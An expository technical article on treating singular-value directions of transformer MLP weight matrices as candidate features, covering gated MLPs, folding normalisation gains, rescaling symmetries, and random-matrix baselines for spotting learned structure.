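# Singular-value directions of MLP weight matrices as candidate features in transformers

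## Gated MLPs, singular value decomposition and features

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to split any matrix into simple parts ranked by size. Since 2022, some researchers have applied it to the weights of language models, hoping that the top-ranked parts correspond to things a model has learned to represent, such as a topic or a grammatical form. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts.

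### The matrices

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. It has a stack of layers, each containing an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks take the current vector as input and add their output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream and say that layers "read from" and "write to" it. Since all layers share the same d coordinates, one can compare a direction that an early layer writes with a direction that a late layer reads.

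Most recent models use a gated MLP. For a residual stream vector x it computes

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up projections, W_gate and W_up, each turn the d numbers of the residual stream into m numbers. The down projection, W_down, turns m numbers back into d. Each of the m inner coordinates is a hidden unit, or neuron. A hidden unit therefore owns one row of the gate projection, one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection, and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe these as two "readers" and a "writer". The unit multiplies what its two readers pick up, after σ has acted on the gate's part, and adds that multiple of its writer to the residual stream.

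Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought this design into transformers. Because it uses three matrices instead of two, he cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. The SwiGLU version predicted held-out text slightly better than the older design (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

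Much of the evidence about singular directions comes from GPT-2, which has the older MLP with two matrices. Ignoring biases, this MLP computes W_out f(W_in x), so one matrix reads the input and one writes the output. The table gives the sizes for the smallest GPT-2, from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu et al., 2022), and for Meta's Llama 3 8B, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

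| Model | Matrix | Rows × columns | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (d = 768, m = 3,072) | W_in | 3,072 × 768 | reads |
| | W_out | 768 × 3,072 | writes |
| Llama 3 8B (d = 4,096, m = 14,336) | W_gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | reads |
| | W_up | 14,336 × 4,096 | reads |
| | W_down | 4,096 × 14,336 | writes |

Across the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, the three MLP matrices contain about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, which is one reason to want a method that works on them.

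This change of design affects how results from GPT-2 apply to newer models with gated MLPs. In GPT-2, one row of W_in determines how strongly a hidden unit responds. In a gated MLP, the response is the product of two factors, and a direction from the gate projection describes only one of them.

### Read, scale, write

Take any matrix M with m rows and d columns. Its SVD is the sum

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

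with as many terms as the smaller of m and d. The vectors v₁, v₂, … have d entries each, have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The vectors u₁, u₂, … have m entries and the same two properties. The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. (Most texts write σ for them, but σ already stands for the activation function above.)

Each term is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it takes the dot product v·x, which measures how much of x lies along v, multiplies the result by s, and outputs that multiple of u. The input direction v, output direction u and singular value s form a singular triple, and the output of the whole matrix is the sum of the outputs of its triples. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) build on this decomposition by treating each rank-one term as a unit that could, in principle, carry a separate subfunction of the layer.

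A 2 × 2 case shows the arithmetic. Let M be a toy gate projection with two hidden units, whose rows are (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its SVD splits it like this:

```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The first term has singular value √45 ≈ 6.71, input direction v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and output direction u₁ = (0.32, 0.95). The second has singular value √5 ≈ 2.24, input direction v₂ = (0.71, −0.71) and output direction u₂ = (0.95, −0.32). For the input x = (1, 0), the component along each input direction is 0.71. The first term scales this to 4.74 and multiplies it by u₁, giving (1.5, 4.5). The second scales it to 1.58 and multiplies it by u₂, giving (1.5, −0.5). The sum is (3, 4), which equals Mx.

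Neither input direction is a row of M. The top one is a blend of both rows, though it lies about six degrees from the second because that row is longer. Analyzing singular directions is therefore different from analyzing neurons.

The largest singular value belongs to the direction that the matrix stretches most. Because the output directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the output is simply

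|Mx|² = s₁²(v₁·x)² + s₂²(v₂·x)² + …

For an input of length 1, the squares (v·x)² in the example add up to 1, so the squared output length is a weighted average of 45 and 5. It is at most 45, and equals 45 only when x points along v₁ or in the opposite direction. Larger matrices behave the same way.

This calculation uses only M, not the inputs that M receives in practice. Suppose that on real text the residual stream usually has a component of 1 along v₁ and a component of 10 along v₂. The first triple then contributes an output of length 6.7 and the second an output of length 22.4, so the "top" direction contributes less. The average contribution of a triple depends on both s² and the average of (v·x)², and only s² can be computed from the weights alone.

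For the gate and up projections, the residual-stream side of a triple is the input direction v, or read direction. For the down projection, it is the output direction u, or write direction. Papers differ on which side they call left and right. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the SVD to attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, puts vectors on the other side of the matrix, so a head reads from its *left* singular vectors. Llama 3 8B yields 4,096 triples for each MLP matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces one large MLP with many small ones and runs a few of them per token, the inner width can set the limit instead of the residual-stream width. The Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and 128 experts per layer. Each expert is 768 hidden units wide, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties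 with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so each expert matrix has at most 768 triples with a singular value above zero.

Each triple's output direction is a pattern over hidden units, but the function σ acts on each unit separately. In the toy example, an input along v₂ alone produces hidden values in the ratio 3 to −1. If σ sets negative values to zero, as the activation function ReLU does, the result is proportional to (3, 0), which lies partly along u₁, the output direction of the other triple. Two read directions that are perpendicular in the gate projection can therefore mix before the down projection, so the exact SVD of each matrix does not describe the MLP as a whole.

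### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. A property that we can decode from the residual stream is not a feature if no later layer depends on it.

The search for features among singular vectors rests on the hypothesis that features are directions. The dot product of the residual stream with a feature's direction would then give the feature's strength, and a layer that detects the feature would add a multiple of that direction to the residual stream. A matrix that responds to the feature would have to be sensitive to its direction, so the weights should contain some trace of it. If a model represents some properties nonlinearly, a linear tool like the SVD will miss them. A candidate feature is a direction that someone has proposed as a feature but not yet tested.

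A model may need many more features than it has dimensions. It can store them as directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. For example, three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature then also produces a reading of minus half its strength along the other two directions, which does little harm as long as the three seldom occur together. The SVD returns at most d perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, so it cannot list every feature under superposition.

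### Two ways of finding out what a direction means

In its last step, a transformer multiplies the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each possible next token. Vocabulary projection multiplies a direction, which is also a vector of d numbers, by the same matrix. The direction raises the tokens with the highest scores and lowers those with the lowest. If the highest-scoring tokens are "coffee", "tea" and "soda", the direction presumably has something to do with drinks. This reasoning is fairly direct for a write direction, since whatever the layer adds to the residual stream can survive to the final step. For a read direction, it also requires assuming that the model stores information in its middle layers in roughly the form it uses at the end.

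A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on activations, the vectors a model computes when it runs on text. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. The dictionary can hold many more entries than there are dimensions, and the entries need not be perpendicular, so an SAE can in principle represent features in superposition. Researchers usually name an entry by looking at the text that activates it most. SAEs have become a standard tool, but Manvi and Tajreen (2026) object in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* that this method gives meaning to an entry in the learned dictionary and leaves the weights that write to the residual stream unexplained.

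### From neurons to singular vectors

The idea of reading weights through the vocabulary predates the use of the SVD. Geva and colleagues observed that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its output matrix, with one column per hidden unit. Only the coefficients in that sum depend on the input, so each column has what they call a static score for every token, which anyone can compute without running the model. They sampled ten columns per layer from GPT-2 and from a second model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of each column's 30 highest-scoring tokens.

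The annotators could fit 37% of the top tokens to some concept in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors with matching statistics. The gap is real, but the random-vector results also show how readily people find a theme in a list of tokens that has none.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all the weights of a transformer, including the MLP's reading side. The paper describes the approach as "zero-pass" because it does not require running the model. Some of the evidence does not depend on human readers. The researchers projected the weights of two copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starting points, onto the shared vocabulary and found that each layer of one copy matched the corresponding layer of the other. Raw weights from separate training runs have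 no common coordinates, so the projection must preserve something that both copies learned.

These projections took single neurons as the unit of analysis in the MLP. In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture argued on the Alignment Forum that this was the wrong unit, since most neurons seem to mix several unrelated concepts. They proposed taking the SVD of each weight matrix and projecting the singular vectors instead. They reasoned that a weight matrix is a linear map on the residual stream and acts most strongly along its top singular vectors, so these are a natural place to look for directions that matter to the network's computation. In GPT-2, many of the projected singular vectors gave lists of related words.

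*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) places Millidge and Black's proposal after earlier work that used the SVD to describe how purely linear networks learn, and work that used a different factorisation to group neuron activations. Millidge and Black added a method that needs only the weights of a trained transformer.

### The attraction, and the open question

Computing the SVD of MLP weights requires no text and no training, which saves computation and avoids bias from the choice of inputs. An explanation built from activations holds for the inputs that someone chose to run, and Dar and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to hold for others. The weights are the same for every input. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) presents the SVD of MLP weights as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that is faster by orders of magnitude, though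 its experiments also use only models from the GPT-2 family.

The SVD returns a ranked list of perpendicular directions for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. Because the method guarantees the ranking and the right angles, they are not evidence that a direction corresponds to anything the model uses.

A measurement by Manvi and Tajreen, who work at the small company Aquin Labs, suggests that this is hard to settle even for the simplest kind of use. They ran Google's Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and measured the share of the down projection's output (by squared length) that lay along each write direction, beyond the share along a random direction. In the five layers they tabulate, a singular direction of the whole matrix scored between 1.2% and 1.6% on average. Directions from separate SVDs of blocks of hidden units scored between 11% and 17% in four of those layers, but no higher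 than the whole-matrix directions in the last.

Their conclusion that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly seems too quick. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same output can be counted many times, whereas perpendicular directions each capture a separate part of it. The comparison involves 36 directions at the paper's default settings, and 36 perpendicular directions at about 1.5% each would cover roughly half of the layer's output, which has 2,304 dimensions. By this estimate, the top singular directions do account for a substantial share of the output. The energy figures cannot show whether any one of them carries a single feature or parts of several.

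## Preparing the matrices and computing the directions

Choosing which matrix to decompose takes more thought than computing the SVD, which takes one line of code. Many different sets of weights can implement exactly the same MLP, and some of them have different singular directions. For one layer of a gated model, the procedure has five steps.

1. Arrange every weight matrix as output × input.
2. Fold the normalisation around the MLP into the weights, and decide what to do about biases.
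3. Fix the scale of each hidden unit's up row relative to its down column, and weight the up rows by how open their gates usually are.
4. Compute the SVD of each matrix.
5. Keep the side of each singular triple that has d entries.

```
gate, up, down = layer weights, converted to 32-bit numbers
if stored as input × output: transpose all three
                             # now gate, up: m × d   down: d × m

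gate = gate · diag(gain)
up   = up · diag(gain)
if the norm is LayerNorm:    subtract its mean from each row of gate and up,
                             and from each column of down
if a norm follows the MLP:   down = diag(post_gain) · down

for each hidden unit j:
    c = sqrt( length(down[:, j]) / length(up[j, :]) )
    up[j, :]   = up[j, :] · c
    down[:, j] = down[:, j] / c
up = diag(mean_gate) · up    # the only line that needs text

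read directions  = right singular vectors of gate, and of up
write directions = left singular vectors of down
```

### Orientation

When a layer computes Wx, W has one row per output and one column per input, and its right singular vectors are the input directions. PyTorch's linear layers store W this way, but the GPT-2 code in Hugging Face's Transformers library stores the transpose. Transposing turns each term s·uvᵀ of the SVD into s·vuᵀ, so the singular values stay the same and the input and output directions swap. A script written for Llama and run unchanged on GPT-2 will return patterns over hidden units instead of read directions.

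Swapping the left and right singular vectors of an MLP weight matrix is an easy mistake to catch. In the smallest GPT-2, a residual-stream direction has 768 entries and a pattern over hidden units has 3,072, so multiplying the wrong one by the unembedding matrix produces an error. The combined value and output matrix of an attention head is 768 × 768, so a script with the same mistake will run and report the directions the head reads from the residual stream as the directions it writes to it.

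Published formulas vary in the same way. *Beyond Components* writes xW, with x as a row vector, so its input matrix for GPT-2 is wide; it would be tall if the product were written Wx.

### Normalisation and biases

The MLP does not receive the residual stream vector x itself. The model first normalises x. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. With γ for the vector of gains, the gate projection computes

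W_gate(γ ⊙ x) / rms(x) = (W_gate diag(γ)) x / rms(x)

so one can multiply column i of W_gate by γᵢ and drop the gains from the normalisation. The same goes for the up projection. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, fold the gains in this way before they merge separately trained models. The division by rms(x) remains, but it only changes the length of the vector. A read direction of the folded matrix is therefore directly comparable with the residual stream.

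Folding can change the directions substantially. The toy gate projection with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a top read direction of (0.71, 0.71). If the gains are 1 and 2, the folded rows are (3, 0) and (4, 10), and the top read direction becomes (0.40, 0.92), about 22 degrees away.

The unfolded matrix is also arbitrary in a way that the folded one is not. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column of both W_gate and W_up leaves the function alone, and Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, lists this kind of trade among the exact symmetries of deep networks. In the toy example, gains of 1 and 1 with rows (3, 0) and (4, 10) give the same layer as gains of 1 and 2 with the original rows. The stored matrices have different singular directions, but the folded ones are identical. (Google's Gemma models set a small trap here. Their code multiplies by one plus the stored number,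 so the stored number is not the gain.)

GPT-2 and many other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean over its d coordinates. Li and Shen write this subtraction as multiplication by the matrix C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of d ones. LayerNorm without its learned parameters is then RMSNorm applied to Cx. Folding gives W_in diag(γ) C, which scales the columns of W_in and then subtracts each row's mean from that row. This matrix maps the all-ones vector to zero, so GPT-2's input matrices have at most 767 nonzero singular values. Every later layer and the final unembedding also receive the stream through a LayerNorm, so anything a layer writes along the all-ones vector has no effect on them. Subtracting each column's mean from that column of W_out removes this component.

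Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The gains of this extra RMSNorm multiply the rows of W_down, so the matrix to decompose is diag(γ_post) W_down. Dividing by the root mean square again changes only the overall size, but it means that when the output of one triple grows, the contributions of the others shrink. Manvi and Tajreen take their write directions for Gemma-2-2B from the stored down projection and, in their steering test, add them to the stream after the normalisation. This skips the gains, so the vector they add can differ from what the layer would write.

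The table lists the preparation for each model. The entries for EleutherAI's open Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B follow Li and Shen.

| Model | Norm before the MLP | Biases in the MLP | What to fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia | LayerNorm | yes | gains and mean subtraction |
| OLMo-7B | LayerNorm without learned parameters | no | mean subtraction |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | no | gains |
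| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm, and another after the MLP | no | both sets of gains |

GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector after each MLP matrix, b_in after the input matrix and b_out after the output matrix. (LayerNorm's bias β adds W_in β to b_in.) *Beyond Components* includes these biases in the SVD by appending a 1 to the input and the bias to the matrix. In output × input form, the augmented input matrix is [b_in, W_in], with 3,072 rows and 769 columns. The paper's experiments switch singular triples on and off inside the running model, so its decomposition must reproduce each layer exactly.

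Leaving the biases out seems better for finding candidate features. A read direction of the augmented matrix has 769 entries, and once we drop the entry for the constant, the remaining vectors are generally no longer perpendicular or of length 1. On the output side, the bias adds b_out b_outᵀ to W_out W_outᵀ, which pulls the top write directions towards a vector that the layer adds on every token. The strength of this pull is arbitrary, because appending 10 instead of 1 and dividing the biases by 10 gives the same function with a bias term one hundredth the size. This choice doesn't arise in Llama-style models because their MLPs have no biases, which *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) takes as part of the Llama template.

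### The free scale of a hidden unit

Write aⱼ and bⱼ for the gate and up rows of hidden unit j, and wⱼ for its down column. The unit adds

σ(aⱼ·x)(bⱼ·x) wⱼ

to the residual stream. Multiply bⱼ by any nonzero number c and divide wⱼ by c, and the result is the same for every input x. Li and Shen state this as a symmetry of gated MLPs in general, and Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves it for SwiGLU, including versions with biases.

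The singular vectors, however, do change. The write directions are the eigenvectors of

W_down W_downᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w_m w_mᵀ

and the rescaling divides the term for unit j by c². So the write directions are a weighted summary of the units' write vectors, and nothing in the function of the layer determines the weights. By making c small enough for one unit, one can bring the top write direction as close as one likes to that unit's own write vector without changing a single prediction.

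Two hidden units are enough to see this. Let unit A write along (1, 0) and unit B along (0.6, 0.8). The sum of their terms is

```
| 1.36  0.48 |
| 0.48  0.64 |
```

with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and the top write direction is (0.89, 0.45). Now triple B's down column, to (1.8, 2.4), and divide its up row by three. The sum becomes

```
| 4.24  4.32 |
| 4.32  5.76 |
```

with eigenvalues of about 9.39 and 0.61, and a top write direction of (0.64, 0.77). The direction has turned by 23 degrees, and the MLP computes exactly what it did before. The up projection turns as well. If A and B had up rows of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) too, dividing B's row by three would move the top read direction from (0.89, 0.45) to (1.00, 0.05), which is 23 degrees the other way.

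Some other changes preserve the function without moving any read or write direction. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the terms of the sum, and flipping the signs of bⱼ and wⱼ together leaves wⱼwⱼᵀ unchanged. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out that the hidden units do not allow general rotations, because σ acts on each unit separately. Once the gains are in the weights, however, one can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates to match, as Li and Shen show. The singular directions then rotate too, so their angles to the residual stream and to the rows of the unembedding matrix stay the same.

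The gate projection has no free scale in a SwiGLU model. Scaling aⱼ changes the input of σ, which is SiLU in SwiGLU, and doubling the input of SiLU does not double its output (SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76). Scaling the input of ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so a ReLU gate would have its own free scale. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) draws this contrast and groups GELU, the function in GPT-2, with SiLU. GPT-2's matrices therefore have no exact rescaling ambiguity, but the up and down projections of newer models do, so a method that gave well-defined write directions in GPT-2 does not necessarily give them in Llama.

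The gate projection has a definite scale, but this does not make the ranking of its directions meaningful. The length of a gate row affects how sharply the unit switches between closed and open. The top read directions of the gate projection are weighted towards units with long gate rows, but such a unit can contribute very little if its up row and down column are short.

### Does training settle the scale?

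Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little during training, could in principle equalise the lengths of bⱼ and wⱼ. In its classical form, it adds a penalty proportional to |bⱼ|² + |wⱼ|². Multiplying bⱼ by c and dividing wⱼ by c changes this sum to c²|bⱼ|² + |wⱼ|²/c², which is smallest when the two rescaled vectors have equal length. If a model had fully minimised its loss plus this penalty, the two vectors in each pair would therefore have equal length.

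For gradient descent with very small steps, one can also work out how fast this happens. The loss L does not change with c, and differentiating with respect to c gives

bⱼ·∇L(bⱼ) = wⱼ·∇L(wⱼ)

where ∇L(bⱼ) is the gradient with respect to bⱼ. So the gradient changes |bⱼ|² and |wⱼ|² by the same amount, and only the decay reduces the difference between them. With decay strength λ, the difference shrinks as e^(−2λt).

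Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. The equality above therefore no longer controls the update, and Shirodkar argues that Adam drifts along symmetries of this kind. AdamW's decay step multiplies both vectors by the same factor, so by itself it doesn't change the ratio of their lengths. A rough balance is still plausible, because bⱼ and wⱼ both have d entries and Adam takes steps of similar size for each entry. This argument applies to typical units and doesn't guarantee balance in any particular one.

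There is some evidence that training does not simply undo an imbalance. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports training small SwiGLU models after rescaling their up and down projections. In a 48-layer model with 63.3 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 34.78 points higher with ordinary training than with the paper's correction for the symmetry. This was a single run, and perplexity does not measure the final lengths, but an imbalance that disappeared within the first few steps would be unlikely to raise it so much.

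Kim measured imbalances between paired attention matrices, rather than between up rows and down columns, in eight public models. Equalising the norms took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Even such a seemingly mild range would turn the top write direction in the example by about 9 degrees if units A and B were at opposite ends of it. For a SwiGLU model, anyone with the weights can compute the ratio |bⱼ|/|wⱼ| for every unit in seconds, and it would be sensible to report its spread alongside any write directions.

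Processing after training can shift the scale again. Kim notes that some quantisation methods, which store weights with fewer bits, first move scale from one matrix into its neighbour. A quantised release of a model may therefore have noticeably different singular directions from the original, even if it computes almost the same function.

Kim studies the use of gradients to rank parts of a network, where the consequences were sometimes large. In the worst case, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions and differed only in the scale of their attention matrices. Kim removed from each version the 22 attention heads that its gradients ranked lowest. The two sets differed in four heads, and the versions then scored 50.92% and 94.84%. This result doesn't establish a comparable effect for singular vectors, but the source of the problem is the same.

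### Choosing a scale

The easiest fix is to adopt a convention. Kim's formula for balancing a pair of matrices also works for a single hidden unit. With c = √(|wⱼ|/|bⱼ|), both vectors have length √(|bⱼ||wⱼ|) after balancing, whichever version of the model we start from. If A and B originally had up rows of length 1, balancing turns the tripled version back into the original, and the top write direction is (0.89, 0.45) again. Balancing has to come after folding because the gains affect the length of the up rows.

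Balancing makes the computed directions reproducible, but equally consistent conventions can give different directions. For example, one could scale every row of the up projection to length 1 and move the remaining scale into the down projection. If |b||w| is 1 for unit A and 3 for unit B, balancing gives a top write direction of (0.73, 0.69), while this alternative gives (0.64, 0.77), which is 7 degrees away. Kim similarly cautions that balancing made both versions of each classifier agree on which attention heads to remove, but removing those heads could still reduce accuracy.

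A less arbitrary choice is possible if one runs the model on a sample of text and multiplies each down column by the root mean square of its hidden unit's value. A factor c that increases the hidden value shrinks the column by the same factor, so c cancels, and each column's length becomes that of the unit's typical output. The drawback is that the directions then depend on the choice of text, which the weight-based approach was meant to avoid.

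### An effective up matrix

The up projection has a further problem. On a given token, the path through it is the linear map

W_down diag(σ(W_gate x)) W_up

and the middle factor changes with every x. An up row may respond strongly and add nothing because its gate is near zero. If the gate value is slightly negative, which SiLU permits, the contribution even changes sign. The matrix W_up thus has no fixed effect of its own for an SVD to summarise.

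Manvi and Tajreen replace the middle factor with its average, diag(ḡ), where ḡⱼ is the mean gate value of hidden unit j over a sample of text. They then decompose the effective matrix diag(ḡ) W_up, in which a row counts for more if its gate is usually open. Suppose two units have up rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and mean gate values of 0.9 and 0.1. The raw matrix is the identity, which stretches all directions equally and so has no top direction, but the top direction of the effective matrix is (1, 0).

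In the paper's tests on Gemma-2-2B, which decomposed the matrices in blocks, directions from the raw up projection failed, and directions from effective matrices passed in all 26 layers. This is weaker support than it sounds because the paper sets lower pass marks for effective matrices. The required margin over random directions falls from 0.005 to 0.002, and the minimum score for how well the directions reconstruct the output falls from 0.15 to 0.08. The paper also searches over several variants and keeps the best one that passes.

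Averaging underweights rare features. A unit whose gate reaches 5 on one token in a hundred and stays near zero otherwise has a mean gate value of about 0.05, so the effective matrix nearly removes it, even though it may well respond to something specific. Using the root mean square of the gate, which is 0.5 in this case, would shrink it less. Cancellation between positive and negative gate values is probably a smaller problem, since Avrahamy and colleagues note that gate activations are mostly positive, which is why they chose to analyse gate rows instead of up rows.

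Averaging the gates does not settle the free scale either, because a factor c in an up row survives in diag(ḡ) W_up. The factor cancels in W_down diag(ḡ) W_up, which Manvi and Tajreen use as a fallback, because the matching down column contains 1/c. This product is d × d, so each of its singular triples pairs a residual-stream direction the layer reads with one it writes. The product needs no convention about scale, but it describes the layer only with every gate held at its average.

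### Running the SVD

Models usually come with 16-bit weights, which standard SVD routines do not accept, so the weights need to be converted to 32-bit precision first. The folded gate projection of one Llama 3 8B layer (14,336 × 4,096) holds 58.7 million numbers and takes up about 235 megabytes at that precision. The reduced form of the SVD is enough here because it returns all 4,096 triples, and the full form only adds 10,240 vectors in hidden space that no read direction maps to.

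A standard SVD algorithm needs roughly 6md² + 20d³ operations for an m × d matrix with m larger than d. This is about 2.8 trillion operations for one matrix and 270 trillion for all 96 MLP matrices. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the entire decomposition takes as much arithmetic as processing about 17,000 tokens. In practice it takes longer than processing that many tokens, because SVD routines use graphics processors less efficiently than plain matrix multiplication does. The computation is still small by the standards of interpretability research.

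One shortcut is to compute the eigenvectors of W_gateᵀ W_gate, which is only 4,096 × 4,096. These are the read directions of W_gate, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For W_down, the corresponding matrix is W_down W_downᵀ. Squaring loses precision for the smallest singular values, but this hardly matters if only the largest are needed. Another shortcut is a truncated SVD, which finds only the leading k triples, usually by multiplying the matrix by a few more than k random vectors and refining the result. This takes much less computation when k is 50, but it converges slowly if the singular values just after the k-th are nearly as large. A full SVD is fast enough for matrices of this size to be the safer default.

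### The two sides of a triple

The hidden side of each triple, which has one entry per hidden unit, is also worth saving. For the gate projection, it gives the pattern of inputs to σ that the read direction produces. For the down projection, it gives the pattern of hidden values that makes the layer write along the write direction.

Because each of these patterns has length 1, its squared entries add up to 1 and give each unit's share. In the toy gate projection without gains, the hidden side of the top triple is (0.32, 0.95), so the shares are 10% and 90%. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives the effective number of units, here about 1.2. In a real model, a triple whose effective number is close to 1 essentially represents a single neuron, so any conclusion about its direction applies to that neuron.

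The sign of a triple is arbitrary because negating both u and v leaves s·uvᵀ unchanged, and different libraries may return different signs for the same matrix. But in the gate projection, moving the residual stream along v opens the gates of units with positive entries in the hidden pattern u and closes those with negative entries, and moving it along −v does the reverse. A single gate triple can therefore respond to two unrelated properties, one for each sign, so an analysis has to examine both ends of every direction, and Llama 3 8B has 393,216 directions.

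## Deciding which directions carry learned structure

The 393,216 directions are too many to examine one at a time, and many may be left over from the random numbers that filled each weight matrix before training. Training changes a matrix much more in some directions than in others. One can shorten the list by looking for directions whose singular values would be very unlikely in a purely random matrix.

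### The random baseline

Take an m × d matrix, with m larger than d, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the matrix is large, nearly all of its singular values lie between two edges:

lower edge z₋ = τ(√m − √d)

upper edge z₊ = τ(√m + √d)

This is part of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967. The law also gives the density of singular values at each point z between the edges:

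p(z) = √((z₊² − z²)(z² − z₋²)) / (π d τ² z)

For the gate projection of Llama 3 8B, √m is 119.7 and √d is 64, so the edges are at about 56τ and 184τ.

| Matrix | Size | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest), W_in | 3,072 × 768 | 28τ | 83τ |
| Gemma-2-2B, gate | 9,216 × 2,304 | 48τ | 144τ |
| Llama 3 8B, gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 56τ | 184τ |
| Any square matrix with d = 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0 | 128τ |

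Even a random gate projection therefore has a largest singular value 3.3 times its smallest. Its singular values, plotted in descending order, slope steadily downwards, so a downward slope in a trained matrix is not evidence of learning. However, the range of singular values in a random matrix of this size has sharp limits. The largest usually falls within about half a τ of 184τ, so a value of 190τ would be a clear departure from what a random matrix produces.

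Large outliers inflate the standard deviation of the trained matrix's entries, which is the obvious choice for τ. Suppose outliers account for 20% of the sum of squared singular values. The random-looking remainder then has a standard deviation 11% below the measured one, so its edges are at about 50τ and 164τ. Ordinary values between 50τ and the predicted lower edge of 56τ would look like unusually small outliers.

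Folding the normalisation gains into the weights causes a larger problem. The law assumes that all entries have the same standard deviation, but folding multiplies each column by its own gain. In an untrained gate projection where half of the gains are 1 and half are 2, the standard deviation over all the folded entries is 1.58τ, which puts the upper edge at about 290τ. But the 2,048 columns with a gain of 2 have a top singular value of about 330τ on their own, and the top singular value of the whole matrix can't be smaller, so the test would give a false positive. It is safer to shuffle the entries of the stored matrix at random, apply the same gains and any other scaling, and use the singular values of the result as the baseline.

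Products of matrices also need their own baseline. The product W_down diag(ḡ) W_up, which describes an MLP with its gates held at their averages, would not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even if both projections were random. One can get a baseline for it by shuffling each projection separately before multiplying. Similarly, *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2026) proves that the attention matrix, which a model computes afresh for each input, departs from the law that earlier work had assumed for it.

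### Learning that leaves no outlier

A matrix can contain learned structure even when all its singular values lie in the bulk (the range between the edges). Suppose training adds a rank-one term of size t to a random gate projection. For large matrices, random matrix theory gives an exact threshold of τ(md)^¼, which is about 88τ here. If t is below this threshold, no singular value leaves the bulk, and no singular vector points noticeably along the learned direction.

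At t = 120τ, the largest singular value is 192τ, just outside the bulk, and the top read direction is still 42 degrees away from the learned one. At t = 239τ, the largest singular value is 277τ and the angle is 17 degrees. A singular value slightly above the bulk is therefore good evidence of learning, but its direction is only a rough guide to what the matrix learned. Real training adds many terms that depend on one another and on the initial weights, so these numbers are only approximate for trained models.

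### Close singular values

If two singular values are exactly equal, the SVD does not determine their individual directions, only the planes those directions span. Rotating the two input directions within their plane, and the two output directions by the same angle within theirs, gives the same matrix.

Values that are nearly equal cause almost the same trouble. Compare these two matrices:

```
| 1.010  0     |        | 1.010  0.005 |
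| 0      1.000 |        | 0.005  1.000 |
```

The top input direction is (1, 0) for the left matrix and (0.92, 0.38) for the right one, so a change of 0.005 turned it by 22.5 degrees.

The distance between a singular value and its neighbours is the spectral gap. Wedin's bound shows how the gap protects directions from small changes. Let g = s_k − s_{k+1} be the gap below the k-th singular value, E the change to the matrix, and ‖E‖ the largest singular value of E. If ‖E‖ is less than g, the largest angle θ between the old and new spaces spanned by the top k input directions satisfies

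sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (g − ‖E‖)

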